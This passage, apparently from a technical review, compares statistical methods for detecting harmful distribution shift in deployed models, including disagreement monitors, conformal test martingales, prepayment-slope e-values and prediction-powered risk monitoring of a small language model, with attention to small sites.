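Whether disagreement reveals harm also depends on the type of model. Ginsberg and colleagues give the example of models that can only draw straight lines when the true boundary between two classes is curved. Far from the training data, all the models that are accurate on that data may be wrong in the same way, so they do not disagree. Very flexible models have the opposite problem, because they can disagree about cases only slightly outside the training data.

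The guarantees also assume no concept shift. Under pure concept shift, every model makes the same predictions as before, so the disagreement rate does not change.

Even without concept shift, disagreement does not prove harm. Nguyen and colleagues show that if a shift harms the model, some accurate rival model must disagree with it more than before, provided that the true rule is among the models considered. Their argument for the converse, that increased disagreement implies harm, requires disagreement to rise by at least $2(\kappa + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error rate on the old data and $\kappa$ is an upper limit on how much the shift can change the probability of any event. But disagreement is itself an event, so its probability cannot rise by more than $\kappa$. The condition can therefore never hold, and the converse remains unproved.

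### Later tests and improvements

Two of D3M's developers later worked on CALD, a similar monitor for tabular foundation models, which read a table of labelled examples and predict new rows without retraining. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes how CALD briefly adjusts the model's last layers, trying to make it contradict its original predictions on the new cases while staying correct on a labelled reference set. This is difficult if the two sets are alike, so an unusually low error on the reference set triggers the alarm.

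CALD was tested on 14 shifts with two foundation models, batches of 128 cases and a 5% false-alarm rate. With the better of the two models, it detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time. It detected the seventh, a shift from Cleveland to Hungarian heart disease patients, 71% of the time. Simply tracking the model's confidence detected that shift slightly more often, at 74%.

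CALD also raised alarms about some harmless shifts. When the patients in a hospital-readmission dataset changed from emergency to planned admissions, the model became 2.3 percentage points more accurate, but CALD raised an alarm in at least 92% of trials. The paper explains why with a formula for the loss of accuracy:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(r - 1)\,\ell\big]$$

where $r$ is how many times more common a case is in the new data and $\ell$ is 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. Only changes in the frequency of cases that the model gets wrong affect accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong for 2% of one group of patients and 18% of another, and the groups are equally large. If the first group grows to 80%, the error rate falls from 10% to 5.2%. If the second does, it rises to 14.8%. Both shifts are the same size, and without labels a monitor cannot be sure which group has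 more errors.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues found a flaw in how Detectron trains its rivals when there are more than two classes (*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, 2025). Its loss function rewards a rival for spreading probability evenly over all the classes the model didn't choose. With five classes, if contradicting the model on some type of case is worth twice as much as agreeing, the rival that minimises the loss gives the model's class a probability of 1/3 and the other four 1/6 each. The model's class is still the most probable, so the rival agrees with the model.

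Their alternative loss penalizes only the probability of the original class, so the rival can put the remaining 2/3 on a single class. When they tested it on the heart-disease data with the original five severity levels, the AUROC for telling shifted batches from unshifted ones rose from 0.82 to 0.91 with 10 cases and from 0.91 to 0.98 with 20. They also present a proof that minimizing the new loss always maximizes disagreement, but the five-class example seems to contradict it, since the even split scores just as well under the new loss. For yes-or-no predictions the two losses are identical, so the change would not improve the monitors' heart-disease or slide results in the table.

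### Choosing a monitor for a small site

Detectron trains new rival models on the original training data for every batch it checks. A small hospital often cannot do this, because the training data are other hospitals' patient records. With D3M, the developer can supply the model and the 1,000 recorded disagreement rates, and the hospital only has to run the model on its own patients. However, the developer must first build the Bayesian last layer into the model and tune the monitor. D3M also needs a neural network, whereas Detectron works with the decision-tree models that are common for patient records.

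With only 20 cases, noise causes both missed shifts and false alarms. Suppose a hospital runs 100 checks of this size on patient records, and ten of the checks come after a shift like the one in the heart-disease data. At the average rates in the table, D3M would give two or three true alarms and about nine false ones. The entropy version of Detectron would give about nine true alarms and four or five false ones.

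With 200 cases per check, D3M would detect nearly all ten shifts, but would still raise about nine false alarms. A hospital with 1,000 relevant encounters a year would collect 200 cases in about ten weeks, but would need more than two years of labelled encounters to detect a doubling of missed sepsis cases. If the hospital cannot get the training data, waiting for 200 cases is probably better.

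## Conformal tests on medical-spending and loan data

Label-free monitors cannot detect pure concept shift, so a site also needs true outcomes. When these arrive one at a time, conformal tests let the site check the model after each one without accumulating false alarms. The tests assume nothing about how the model's errors are distributed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) built a monitor from such tests and tried it on several datasets, including the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which covers US health-care costs and has 33,005 records and 107 features.

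### Scores, p-values and prediction sets

A conformal method starts from a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a prediction fits a case. If the model predicts an amount, the score can be the gap between the predicted and the actual amount. For a classifier, it can be one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. The method compares the score of a new case, $v_{\text{new}}$, with the scores $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases that the model was not trained on. The conformal p-value is the share of all $n+1$ scores that are at least as large as the new one:

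$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : v_i \ge v_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}$$

Suppose a model's errors on nine patients were $100, $200, $300, $400, $600, $800, $1,100, $1,500 and $3,000, and its error on a tenth is $1,200. Three of the ten errors, including the new one, are at least $1,200, so the p-value is 3/10.

Before the outcome is known, the same calculation gives a prediction set. The software computes a p-value for each possible answer and keeps the answers with p-values above 0.1. Here, it rejects only answers more than 3,000 dollars from the prediction. If the ten cases are exchangeable, the new case's error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it is the largest one time in ten. The set therefore contains the true answer at least 90% of the time.

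With eight calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/9, or about 0.11. A 90% prediction set excludes only answers with p-values of 0.10 or less, so it has to contain every possible answer.

### What 20 calibration cases guarantee

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets that a site might have drawn. A site has only one, and its actual coverage may be higher or lower. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) gives the distribution of this coverage, a result from 2012 by Vladimir Vovk, one of the founders of the field:

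$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor 0.1\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For 20 cases, this is Beta(19, 2).

| Calibration cases | Distribution | Coverage in 95% of calibration sets | Chance of coverage below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Beta(9, 1) | 66% to 99.7% | 13% |
| 20 | Beta(19, 2) | 75% to 99% | 7% |
| 200 | Beta(181, 20) | 86% to 94% | nearly 0 |
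| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 88% to 92% | nearly 0 |

With 20 cases, there is also a 39% chance that coverage is below the 90% target, and the site would need many more labels to tell whether it was. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee about the one predictor a user has, instead of the average over many predictors. This is more useful to a small site but harder to meet. Even if the site sets its cut-off at the largest score from 20 cases, the chance that coverage reaches 90% is only $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. Raising that chance to 95% takes at least 29 cases.

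### Betting on p-values

To monitor a model, a site calculates a p-value for each new case once its label is known. As long as the data stay exchangeable, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. (Monitors usually replace the 1 in the formula with a random number between 0 and 1 to make this exactly true.) If the model starts making larger errors, small p-values become more common.

A test martingale turns this into a betting game. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes it on each p-value before seeing it. Prinster and colleagues use the betting function

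$$h(p) = 1 + \epsilon\,(p - 0.5), \qquad \epsilon \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

and multiply the wealth by $h(p)$ after each case. With $\epsilon = -1$, the multiplier is $1.5 - p$, which pays off when p-values are small. For p-values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.02, the wealth becomes $1.45 \times 1.40 \times 0.90 \times 1.48 = 2.70$. With $\epsilon = 1$ the bettor profits from large p-values, and with $\epsilon = 0$ there is no bet. If p-values are uniform, the average multiplier is 1 for all three, so the game is fair.

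The alarm threshold follows from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches $c$, and call that time $\tau$. Stopping early does not change the expected wealth in a fair game, so after any number of cases $T$ it is still 1. The wealth is never negative, and it is at least $c$ if the bettor has stopped. Therefore

$$1 = \mathbb{E}\big[M_{\min(\tau, T)}\big] \ge c \cdot P(\tau \le T)$$

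where $M$ is the wealth. The chance of ever reaching $c$ is then at most $1/c$, however long the game lasts. A site that raises the alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, even if it checks after every case. Tests with this property are anytime-valid.

The wealth and the likelihood ratio in Wald's test are both e-values, statistics that are never negative and average at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. An e-value of 100 is at least as strong evidence as a p-value of 0.01, but the reverse does not hold, since a single p-value of 0.01 multiplies the bettor's wealth by only 1.49. E-values are more cautious, but the site can keep multiplying them for as long as it likes.

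Each case can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, so reaching 100 takes at least 12 cases ($1.5^{11} \approx 86$ and $1.5^{12} \approx 130$). No one can know in advance which betting strategy will increase the wealth, so WATCH divides the starting wealth among several. This raises the minimum to about 16 cases.

Realistic changes take much longer to detect. Suppose p-values follow the density $1.5 - p$ after a change, which lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.42. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by 0.043 per case, and a bettor who always uses $\epsilon = -1$ needs about $\log 100 / 0.043 \approx 108$ cases to multiply the wealth by 100. This is the same formula as for the CUSUM's delay, with 0.043 as the evidence per case. The site doesn't have to name an unacceptable error rate for this test, as it does for a CUSUM.

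### Tracking the risk directly

A test martingale detects any change in the scores, including an improvement. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas tests only whether the risk has risen beyond the tolerance. It needs a loss with a known upper limit, such as one that equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, but makes no assumption about how the inputs or outcomes change.

The alarm depends on a lower bound on the current risk and an upper bound on the original risk. The site calculates the upper bound from labelled reference data. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with high probability. Betting is again one way to build the sequence. For each candidate value of the current risk, a bettor stakes money on the losses being higher, and the method discards the value if the bettor wins enough. The lowest remaining value is the lower bound.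 If the upper and lower bounds each have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

Uncertainty about the original risk effectively widens the tolerance. In one simulation, the upper bound from 1,000 reference cases was about 2.5 points above the estimate, and the tolerance was 5 points. If the estimated error rate were 10%, the model's error rate would have to exceed 17.5% before an alarm became likely. With 100 reference cases, the uncertainty would be roughly three times as large, and the error rate would have to exceed about 23%. A small site should therefore take its reference data from the developer if it can, although the tolerance is then relative to the model's error rate on the developer's patients.

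The method distinguished harmful from harmless changes in tests on images. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and set a tolerance of 10 points. Shifting the digits within the image was the only consistently harmful distortion among those they tried, although it looks the mildest to a person. When they added fog to photographs, only the heaviest fog consistently reduced the coverage of prediction sets by more than the tolerance of 5 points.

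If the risk changes during monitoring, the test tracks its average since the start, so a long run of good results delays the alarm, as it does in Wald's test. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 500 cases and then jumps to 30%. The average reaches 17.5% only after another 300 cases, and the alarm comes later still. The site can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. But this removes the limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm. With tests at the 5% level, the site is guaranteed only that a false alarm will take at least 20 cases on average.

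*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related detector whose expected delay is shorter the more the risk has risen. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) also bet directly on whether the risk has exceeded its limit. The open-source library MAPIE now includes the original method, and its documentation lists the need for some labels as a limitation.

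### How WATCH allows for changes in the patients

WATCH starts as an ordinary test martingale, with a second martingale running alongside it on the inputs alone. When the second martingale detects a change in the inputs, WATCH uses a classifier to reweight the calibration set, as PAPE does for accuracy estimates.

Suppose a calibration set has 50 young and 50 elderly patients, and the model's error exceeded 1,000 dollars for 5 of the young and 25 of the elderly. A new error of 1,000 dollars has a p-value of about 0.30. If 80% of the new patients are elderly, the weights are again 1.6 for the elderly and 0.4 for the young. The p-value becomes $(0.4 \times 5 + 1.6 \times 25)/100 = 0.42$, so an error of this size is less surprising.

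In one experiment on the spending data, the researchers shifted the patients towards younger and better-educated people, whose outcomes were easier to predict. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, although the prediction sets covered the true answer more often than before. WATCH narrowed its prediction sets, kept their coverage near 90% and raised no alarm.

Comparing the two monitors also suggests what caused an alarm. An alarm from the main monitor alone points to concept shift. If both react, Prinster and colleagues diagnose an input shift too extreme for the weights to correct. This rule could mislead a hospital where both kinds of shift happen at once, because the second monitor would react to the new patients and hide the concept shift. Poor weights can also set off the main monitor. In a simulation, this happened when a simple classifier estimated the weights, but not when a neural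 network did.

WATCH's definition of a harmless shift is also looser than one based on risk. In the elderly-patient example, the share of errors above 1,000 dollars rises from 30% to 42%. WATCH would widen its prediction sets but raise no alarm, because the link between patient and outcome has not changed. A hospital that cares about error size would also need to track the risk.

### 115 cases on the spending data

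To compare detection speeds, the researchers created concept shifts by altering patients' outcomes based on some of their features. Each shift began 100 cases after deployment. The table gives the average number of cases from shift to alarm with ordinary conformal prediction sets. The alarm thresholds for the first two columns limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. Those for the last two set the average time until a false alarm at 20,000 cases.

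| Dataset | Ordinary martingale | Risk tracking | Martingale, restarted | Risk tracking, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115 | 475 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 192 | 608 | 157 | 157 |
| Superconductors | 170 | 813 | 142 | 188 |

With weighted prediction sets, WATCH took 116 cases to raise an alarm on the spending data, and risk tracking took 537. The ordinary martingale is about as fast as WATCH, so weighting barely slows detection, but it also doesn't explain WATCH's advantage over risk tracking.

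Part of the martingale's advantage probably comes from using the size of each error, whereas the risk tracker recorded only whether the true answer fell inside the prediction set. Another part comes from the risk tracker's long memory. When the researchers used versions of both methods that restart at every case, the gap nearly disappeared on the spending data and vanished on the bike data. However, restarted risk tracking is slow to compute.

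A small site with 100 labelled cases a year would take almost 14 months to collect even 115 cases, and WATCH would need the label for every one. The experiment also used about 11,000 records, a third of the total, as the calibration set.

### A corrected theorem and a fixed calibration set

The first four versions of the WATCH paper stated its main theorem without a necessary assumption. According to the theorem, correct weights make the p-values both uniform and independent, as betting requires. The researchers found the gap while using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. Their counterexample has three yes-or-no cases. Each p-value is uniform, but when the second is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor who stakes money only when the second is below 0.5 gains 8.3% on average even though the hypothesis is true, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

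The fifth version adds the condition of bag sufficiency, which means that the next case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. An epidemic could violate it, because the latest patients reveal more about the next one than earlier patients do. The correction does not affect the experiments, in which the cases were independent.

A second limitation matters more for a small site. Once WATCH starts to adapt, it saves computation by comparing all later cases with one fixed calibration set, so any peculiarity of that set affects all the later p-values. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires a set large enough to match the true distribution of scores.

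Twenty calibration cases are not enough for this. With a fixed set of 20, the long-run average of the p-values typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.06, even if nothing has changed. A bettor profits in the long run once the difference exceeds roughly 0.045. This happens with nearly half of all such sets, and the sites using them would eventually get a false alarm. With 11,000 cases, the typical difference is only 0.003.

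A site can avoid the problem by adding each new case to the calibration set after testing it. For an ordinary martingale, the false-alarm guarantee then holds from the first case. But after a change, the bad cases are added to the set too. If a site starts with 20 cases and the model fails immediately, then by the 21st new case most of the set will come from after the failure. The p-values will drift back towards uniform, and the monitor may never raise an alarm.

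### Which loans, not how many

All these tests need each case's true outcome, and lenders may wait months or years to learn whether a borrower defaults. They learn sooner about prepayment, when a borrower pays off a mortgage early, because they see it each month. Borrowers often prepay to refinance after interest rates fall. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) monitors models that predict prepayment.

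A fall in interest rates can double the number of prepayments while the model still identifies the right borrowers. Xu separates the two questions with the equation

$$\text{log-odds of prepayment} = \alpha_t + \beta_t\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the log-odds that the model predicts for a loan in month $t$. The intercept $\alpha_t$ moves all loans up or down together. The slope $\beta_t$ is 1 if differences between loans are as large as the model predicts, and lower if the model exaggerates them.

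The monitor treats the month's number of prepayments as fixed and uses only which loans prepaid. Suppose one of three loans prepays, and the model gave them odds of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. If the slope is 1, their chances of being the one that prepaid are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If a refinancing wave doubles all the odds, these chances stay the same because the doubling cancels. If the slope is 0.5, the chances are 0.453, 0.320 and 0.227. If the third loan prepays, the likelihood ratio for a slope of 0.5 over a slope of 1 is 0.227/0.143, or about 1.6. If the first loan prepays, the ratio is about 0.8.

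This ratio is an e-value, since it averages 1 when the slope is 1. For $m$ prepayments in a month, the general form is

$$E_t = e^{(\beta_1 - \beta_0)\,T}\;\frac{Z_m(\beta_0)}{Z_m(\beta_1)}$$

where $\beta_0$ is the lowest acceptable slope, $\beta_1$ is a worse one, $T$ is the sum of $\theta$ over the loans that prepaid, and $Z_m(\beta)$ adds up $e^{\beta T}$ over every possible choice of $m$ loans. The monitor multiplies the monthly values and raises an alarm at 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

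By design, the monitor does not detect an error that affects every loan equally. If twice as many borrowers prepay as the model predicts, it raises no alarm as long as they are the ones the model ranked as most likely to. Xu therefore runs a separate test on the number of prepayments. When only that test raises an alarm, the lender can adjust the model's intercept and leave the rest unchanged.

### Results on Freddie Mac mortgages

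Xu applied the monitor to 1.3 million US mortgages from the housing-finance company Freddie Mac, with data up to 2025. Borrowers prepaid about 1.5% of the loans each month. Some models were retrained every January, while others were frozen in a particular year. Each month's check covered 20,000 loans.

Xu held back the data from 2016 to August 2025 for the final test. On these data, the slope monitor raised no alarm for either the retrained model or the one frozen in 2015. The test of the level raised an alarm for both models in January 2018. Another monitor, which tests for a change in either direction, detected a falling slope for the frozen model in April 2018. That monitor has a weaker guarantee, which is that the average time until a false alarm is at least 20 months.

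These results give the slope monitor only limited support. Before downloading the loan data, Xu predicted that the frozen models would trigger a slope alarm, but the planned test raised none in the final period. Xu also chose the product of monthly e-values as the main test after seeing the results. In a simulation where the slope dropped from 1 to 0.55, a restarted version took a median of 45 months to raise an alarm. A CUSUM took 16 months, but it raised an alarm in 81% of simulations where only the level had changed.

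The study's most useful finding for other sites may be that most month-to-month variation in AUC can occur without any change in the slope. Xu took the actual loans and number of prepayments in each month, held the slope fixed, and simulated which loans prepaid. The simulation reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in the retrained model's AUC from 2004 to 2015 (95% interval 57% to 100%), and 70% in the later period.

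Small lenders would have to wait a long time. The table shows the median time, among simulations that detected the change, to establish that a slope of 0.90 was below 1:

| Loans | Prepayments a month at a 1.5% rate | Months to detect |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 | 26 |
| 5,000 | 75 | 13 |
| 20,000 | 300 | 4 |
| 50,000 | 750 | 2 |

The monitor also skips any month with fewer than five prepayments, so it would skip more than half of the months for a lender with 300 loans. The same method could apply to defaults, but these are usually much rarer than prepayments, and a lender would have to wait for each month's outcomes before testing that month.

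### Monitoring before the outcomes arrive

Waiting for labels adds to the detection delay. Suppose a lender learns 100 outcomes a year, each six months after the decision, and its monitor needs 115 cases to detect a change. The alarm comes about 20 months after the change, by which time the lender has made about 165 decisions with the failing model.

Fraud labels often arrive only after customers notice unauthorised charges. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) studied what a company can monitor while it waits for them, using 590,540 card transactions from a public fraud dataset. Solozobov simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without labels and combined three signals that don't require them: shifts in the model's scores, shifts in its inputs, and its uncertainty. The combination detected artificial input shifts in every monitoring window. As expected, it missed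 every concept shift that left the inputs unchanged.

The perfect detection rate is based on only five monthly windows and on noise that Solozobov added. The monitor also compares its signals with fixed thresholds instead of using an anytime-valid test, so it offers no guarantee about false alarms.

Solozobov's second proposal is to score the evidence from 0 to 1, based on how many decisions have confirmed outcomes, how old those outcomes are, how reliable the model seems, and how well the old data represent the new. After 60 days without labels, the score was 0.42 even when nothing had changed, already below the suggested minimum of 0.5. With concept shift it was 0.24, but a company could not have detected that difference from the three signals. Solozobov set the weights and thresholds by judgement. Still, a lender can see from a falling score that an absence of alarms means less each week.

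A company can extrapolate from the labels that arrive early. If customers normally report half of all fraud within two weeks, 20 reports in that time suggest 40 cases in total. Solozobov describes this approach but does not test it, and warns that the pattern of reporting can change. If a new phone alert leads customers to report 80% of fraud within two weeks, the same 40 cases produce 32 early reports, and the company will estimate 64. Early labels can also distort a conformal test. Fraud that customers notice quickly may differ from fraud that they notice late, so the first labels to arrive are not exchangeable with a calibration set whose outcomes are all known. A lender can avoid this by waiting until every case from a given month has had the same time to resolve, but any alarm will then come later.

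## Monitoring a language model with few human labels

A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repays, but a chatbot's operator needs someone to check whether an answer was right. Human checking is slow and expensive for questions about medicine or law. A second language model can check thousands of answers cheaply, but it also makes mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that uses a person's true labels for a few cases to correct for errors in a labelling model's proxy labels for many more.

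### Correcting the proxy labels

The correction comes from a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose that in one time step the monitor receives $n$ cases with true labels and $N$ cases without. It estimates the current risk as

$$\hat{R} = \underbrace{\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde{\ell}_j}_{\text{unlabelled cases}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - \eta\,\tilde{\ell}_i\right)}_{\text{labelled cases}}$$

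where $\ell$ is the loss according to the true label, $\tilde{\ell}$ is the loss according to the proxy label, and $\eta$ is the weight on the proxy labels. The first term is the average loss on proxy labels, and the second is the correction.

If a model gets 20% of its answers wrong and a poor labelling model marks 40% of them as wrong, the first term averages 40% with a weight of 1. On the answers that a person has also checked, the true error rate is on average 20 points below the proxy rate, so the correction averages −20 points and the estimate averages 20%. In one batch, a person might mark 21 of 100 answers as wrong, while the labelling model marks 42 of the same 100 and 40% of 1,500 other answers as wrong. The estimate is then 40 + 21 − 42 = 19% with a weight of 1, and 20 + 21 − 21 = 20% with a weight of one half.

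The labelling model's bias cancels because it is added once and subtracted once. This works for any weight, as long as the person checks a random sample of the cases and the weight does not depend on the current labels.

A poor proxy does make the estimate noisier, though. If the labelling model tossed a coin for each answer and the weight were 1, the monitor would need about 2.6 times as many human labels to be as precise as with human labels alone. The best weight is

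$$\eta^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(\ell, \tilde{\ell})}{\left(1 + n/N\right)\text{Var}(\tilde{\ell})}$$

For the coin-tosser, the covariance is zero, so the weight is zero and the monitor uses only the human labels. If the labelling model instead agrees with a person on 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, and there are 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one, the best weight is 0.62. The estimate then needs half as many human labels for the same precision.

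Nobody knows the covariance in advance, so the monitor estimates it from the previous 60 steps. Using only past data keeps the current estimate unbiased. The monitor then feeds the estimates into Podkopaev and Ramdas's anytime-valid test of the average risk since the start.

### Thirty steps sooner

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, as it answered questions from collections covering medicine, common sense and other subjects. At each step the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. From step 200 the researchers mixed in harder questions, chosen because a larger model had also failed them. The average risk crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, and the same test with true labels alone did so at about step 530.

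Stronger labelling models shortened the delay, and so did adjusting the weight:

| Labelling model | Alarm with the weight fixed at 1 | Alarm with an adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | step 528 | step 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | step 519 | step 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | step 492 | step 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | step 486 | step 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | step 461 | step 450 |

An alarm at step 500 instead of 530 saves 30 human labels, or 6%. With GPT-4.1, the saving is about 80 labels, or 15%. The gain is proportionally larger when counted from step 280, since any earlier alarm would have been false. Counted that way, the delay falls from 250 steps to 220, or to 170 with GPT-4.1. The savings are useful but modest, and they required 15 proxy labels for each human one. The researchers' default settings also allow a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which many hospitals would find too high.

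For a low-volume site, the number of cases matters as much as the number of labels. Each step uses 16 cases, so a site with 1,000 questions a year would need nearly five years to complete the 300 steps from the change to the alarm. If a person checked every answer instead, the site would take four months to collect the 330 labels that the test needs without a proxy. Prediction-powered monitoring therefore suits a site that has many cases but can't have a person check them all.

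The image experiment gave similar results. The researchers gradually added noise to photographs, and the classifier's average risk crossed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. A label-free monitor never raised an alarm during the experiment. It computes a substitute for the loss from the inputs and the model, counts the cases where this substitute is high, and subtracts an allowance for false positives. This gives a lower bound on the risk, which can stay far below the real value.

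The deployed model can also supply the proxy labels itself. These labels always match its predictions, so the error count would always be zero. The researchers instead used the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the label, which is large when the model's confidence is low. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone, and the method required almost no extra resources.

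### Why a proxy saves so little

A proxy saves more human labels when its verdicts correlate more strongly with people's. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) studied comparisons between two translation systems. They show that with plenty of unlabelled cases, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the proxy's score differences and people's. The same rule applies to a single model's error rate, using the correlation between verdicts. In the example with 90% agreement, that correlation is 0.73, so the proxy would save about 53% of the human labels.

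How often a labelling model agrees with people can be a misleading measure of its usefulness. If the monitored model is 80% accurate, a labelling model that marks every answer as right will agree with people 80% of the time, but it won't reduce the number of human labels needed.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the labelling model is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased method can cut the number of true labels by more than half. The saving can be much smaller. It is 26% if both models answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, and lower still if they tend to make the same mistakes. In the paper's experiments, the saving exceeded half only when the best available models judged much weaker ones, which is not an option for a company that deploys one of the strongest models.

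GPT-4.1 is much stronger than the small model it judged, so the limit of one half does not explain the 15% saving. One likely reason is the choice of questions, since those that were too hard for one larger model may also be too hard for a labelling model. Another is that the correction widens the range of possible estimates. With one true label per step and a weight of 1, a step's estimate can range from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, and the test has to allow for this. According to Zhang and colleagues' analysis, proxy labels speed up detection only if they reduce the variance enough to make up for the wider range.

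With very few labels, the weight becomes unreliable. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows when a weight estimated from $n$ labels helps more than it harms. For normally distributed data and unlimited unlabelled cases, the correlation must exceed $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 50.

Using the same 20 labels to choose the weight and estimate the risk also biases the estimate and tends to make its confidence interval too narrow. A site can avoid this by choosing the weight on half the labels, estimating the risk on the other half, and then swapping the halves, but the correlation must then exceed 0.35. The 60 past labels in Zhang and colleagues' monitor seem to be enough. When they tried an inaccurate labelling model, an adjusted weight did about as well as using true labels alone, while a fixed weight could do worse.

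### The wait for the next label

Labelling one case per step spends the budget evenly, whether or not anything seems wrong. A site could instead label rarely while the model seems fine and check every case once it suspects a problem. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves a limit on how fast this can be if the site decides when to label from its past labels alone:

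$$\text{worst-case delay} \gtrsim \frac{\log A}{h} + \frac{1}{b}$$

The first term is the wait to gather enough evidence, as for a CUSUM, where $A$ sets how rare false alarms are and $h$ is the evidence per labelled case. The second term is an extra wait that depends on $b$, the share of cases the site labels while the model is fine.

If a site labels every hundredth case and the model fails just after a label, 99 cases pass before the next one. A more elaborate schedule does not help, because until the next label arrives, the site has the same information as if the model were still working. The average wait over all possible moments of failure would be half as long, but the bound is for the worst moment.

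Suppose a site wants to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%, with $A = 1{,}000$. The evidence cost is 156 labelled cases. If the site labels 1% of cases in normal times, the two terms add up to 256 cases. If it keeps labelling only 1% after the failure as well, it needs about 15,600. So a site with a small budget gains a lot by concentrating its labels. (The bound is asymptotic, so with realistic numbers the smaller terms it leaves out also matter.)

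No one knows whether any rule based on past labels can reach the bound. The rules that Cao tested label a run of cases, pause when the results look good, then start again. After a real failure, a few correct predictions can end a run by chance, and the site then waits through another pause. In a simulation, the fastest of these rules had an extra delay of 33 to 39 times $1/b$.

### A California income model in other states

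A site can avoid much of this wait by checking the inputs, which don't need labels. Cao's input-triggered rule compares the average inputs in each block of cases with the original averages. If they differ enough, the site labels every case in the next block. The alarm still depends only on true labels.

For example, an income-prediction model built on California census data had an error rate of 17.1% in California, 14.9% in Washington DC and 27.8% in South Dakota. Average inputs in Washington DC and South Dakota differ from California's by similar amounts. With the error limit set at 20.1%, an alarm based on inputs alone would have correctly flagged South Dakota but falsely flagged Washington DC.

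Cao then simulated a stream of cases that switches from California to South Dakota. The table gives the average number of cases from the switch to the alarm, with $A$ set to a million:

| Share labelled before the switch | Random labelling | Timing based on past labels | Timing based on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82,920 | 4,260 | 1,156 |
| 0.5% | 155,557 | 6,800 | 1,225 |
| 0.2% | 195,950 | 16,706 | 1,293 |

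The figures for random labelling are too low because they count each run without an alarm as 200,000 cases. At the smallest budget, 460 of the 500 runs had no alarm. Labelling every case would have taken 878 cases to raise an alarm, so the input-triggered rule came close to the best possible result.

The lower bound accounts for only a small part of its advantage over past labels. At a labelling rate of 1%, the unavoidable wait is 100 cases, while the gap in the table is about 3,100. At 0.2%, the wait is 500 cases and the gap is about 15,400. A better rule based on past labels might therefore close most of the gap.

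### What harmless shifts cost

The input-triggered rule stays within its labeling budget only while the inputs don't change. When the stream switched from California to Washington DC, where the model performed better, the rule triggered labels for 99.8% to 99.9% of the new cases. A site that had planned to label 1% of its cases would have to label almost a hundred times as many. In a second task, predicting travel times, a harmless switch to Alaska triggered labels for about 99.98% of cases.

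Cao's remedy is a second test that collects evidence that the risk is still below the limit. Once this evidence is strong enough, the site treats the new inputs as normal and goes back to labelling only occasionally. In the Washington DC simulation, this cut labelling to about 2% of all cases after the switch, and to less than 1% by the end. Cao tried it only on the income data.

Pure concept shift, by contrast, leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so the site cannot use the inputs to decide when to start labelling, and the wait of $1/b$ applies to every rule. Cao simulated such a shift by randomly reversing some of the true labels. With a budget of 0.5%, the input-triggered rule raised no alarm within 200,000 cases in 316 of 500 runs. The rule based on past labels raised an alarm in every run, after 8,417 cases on average.

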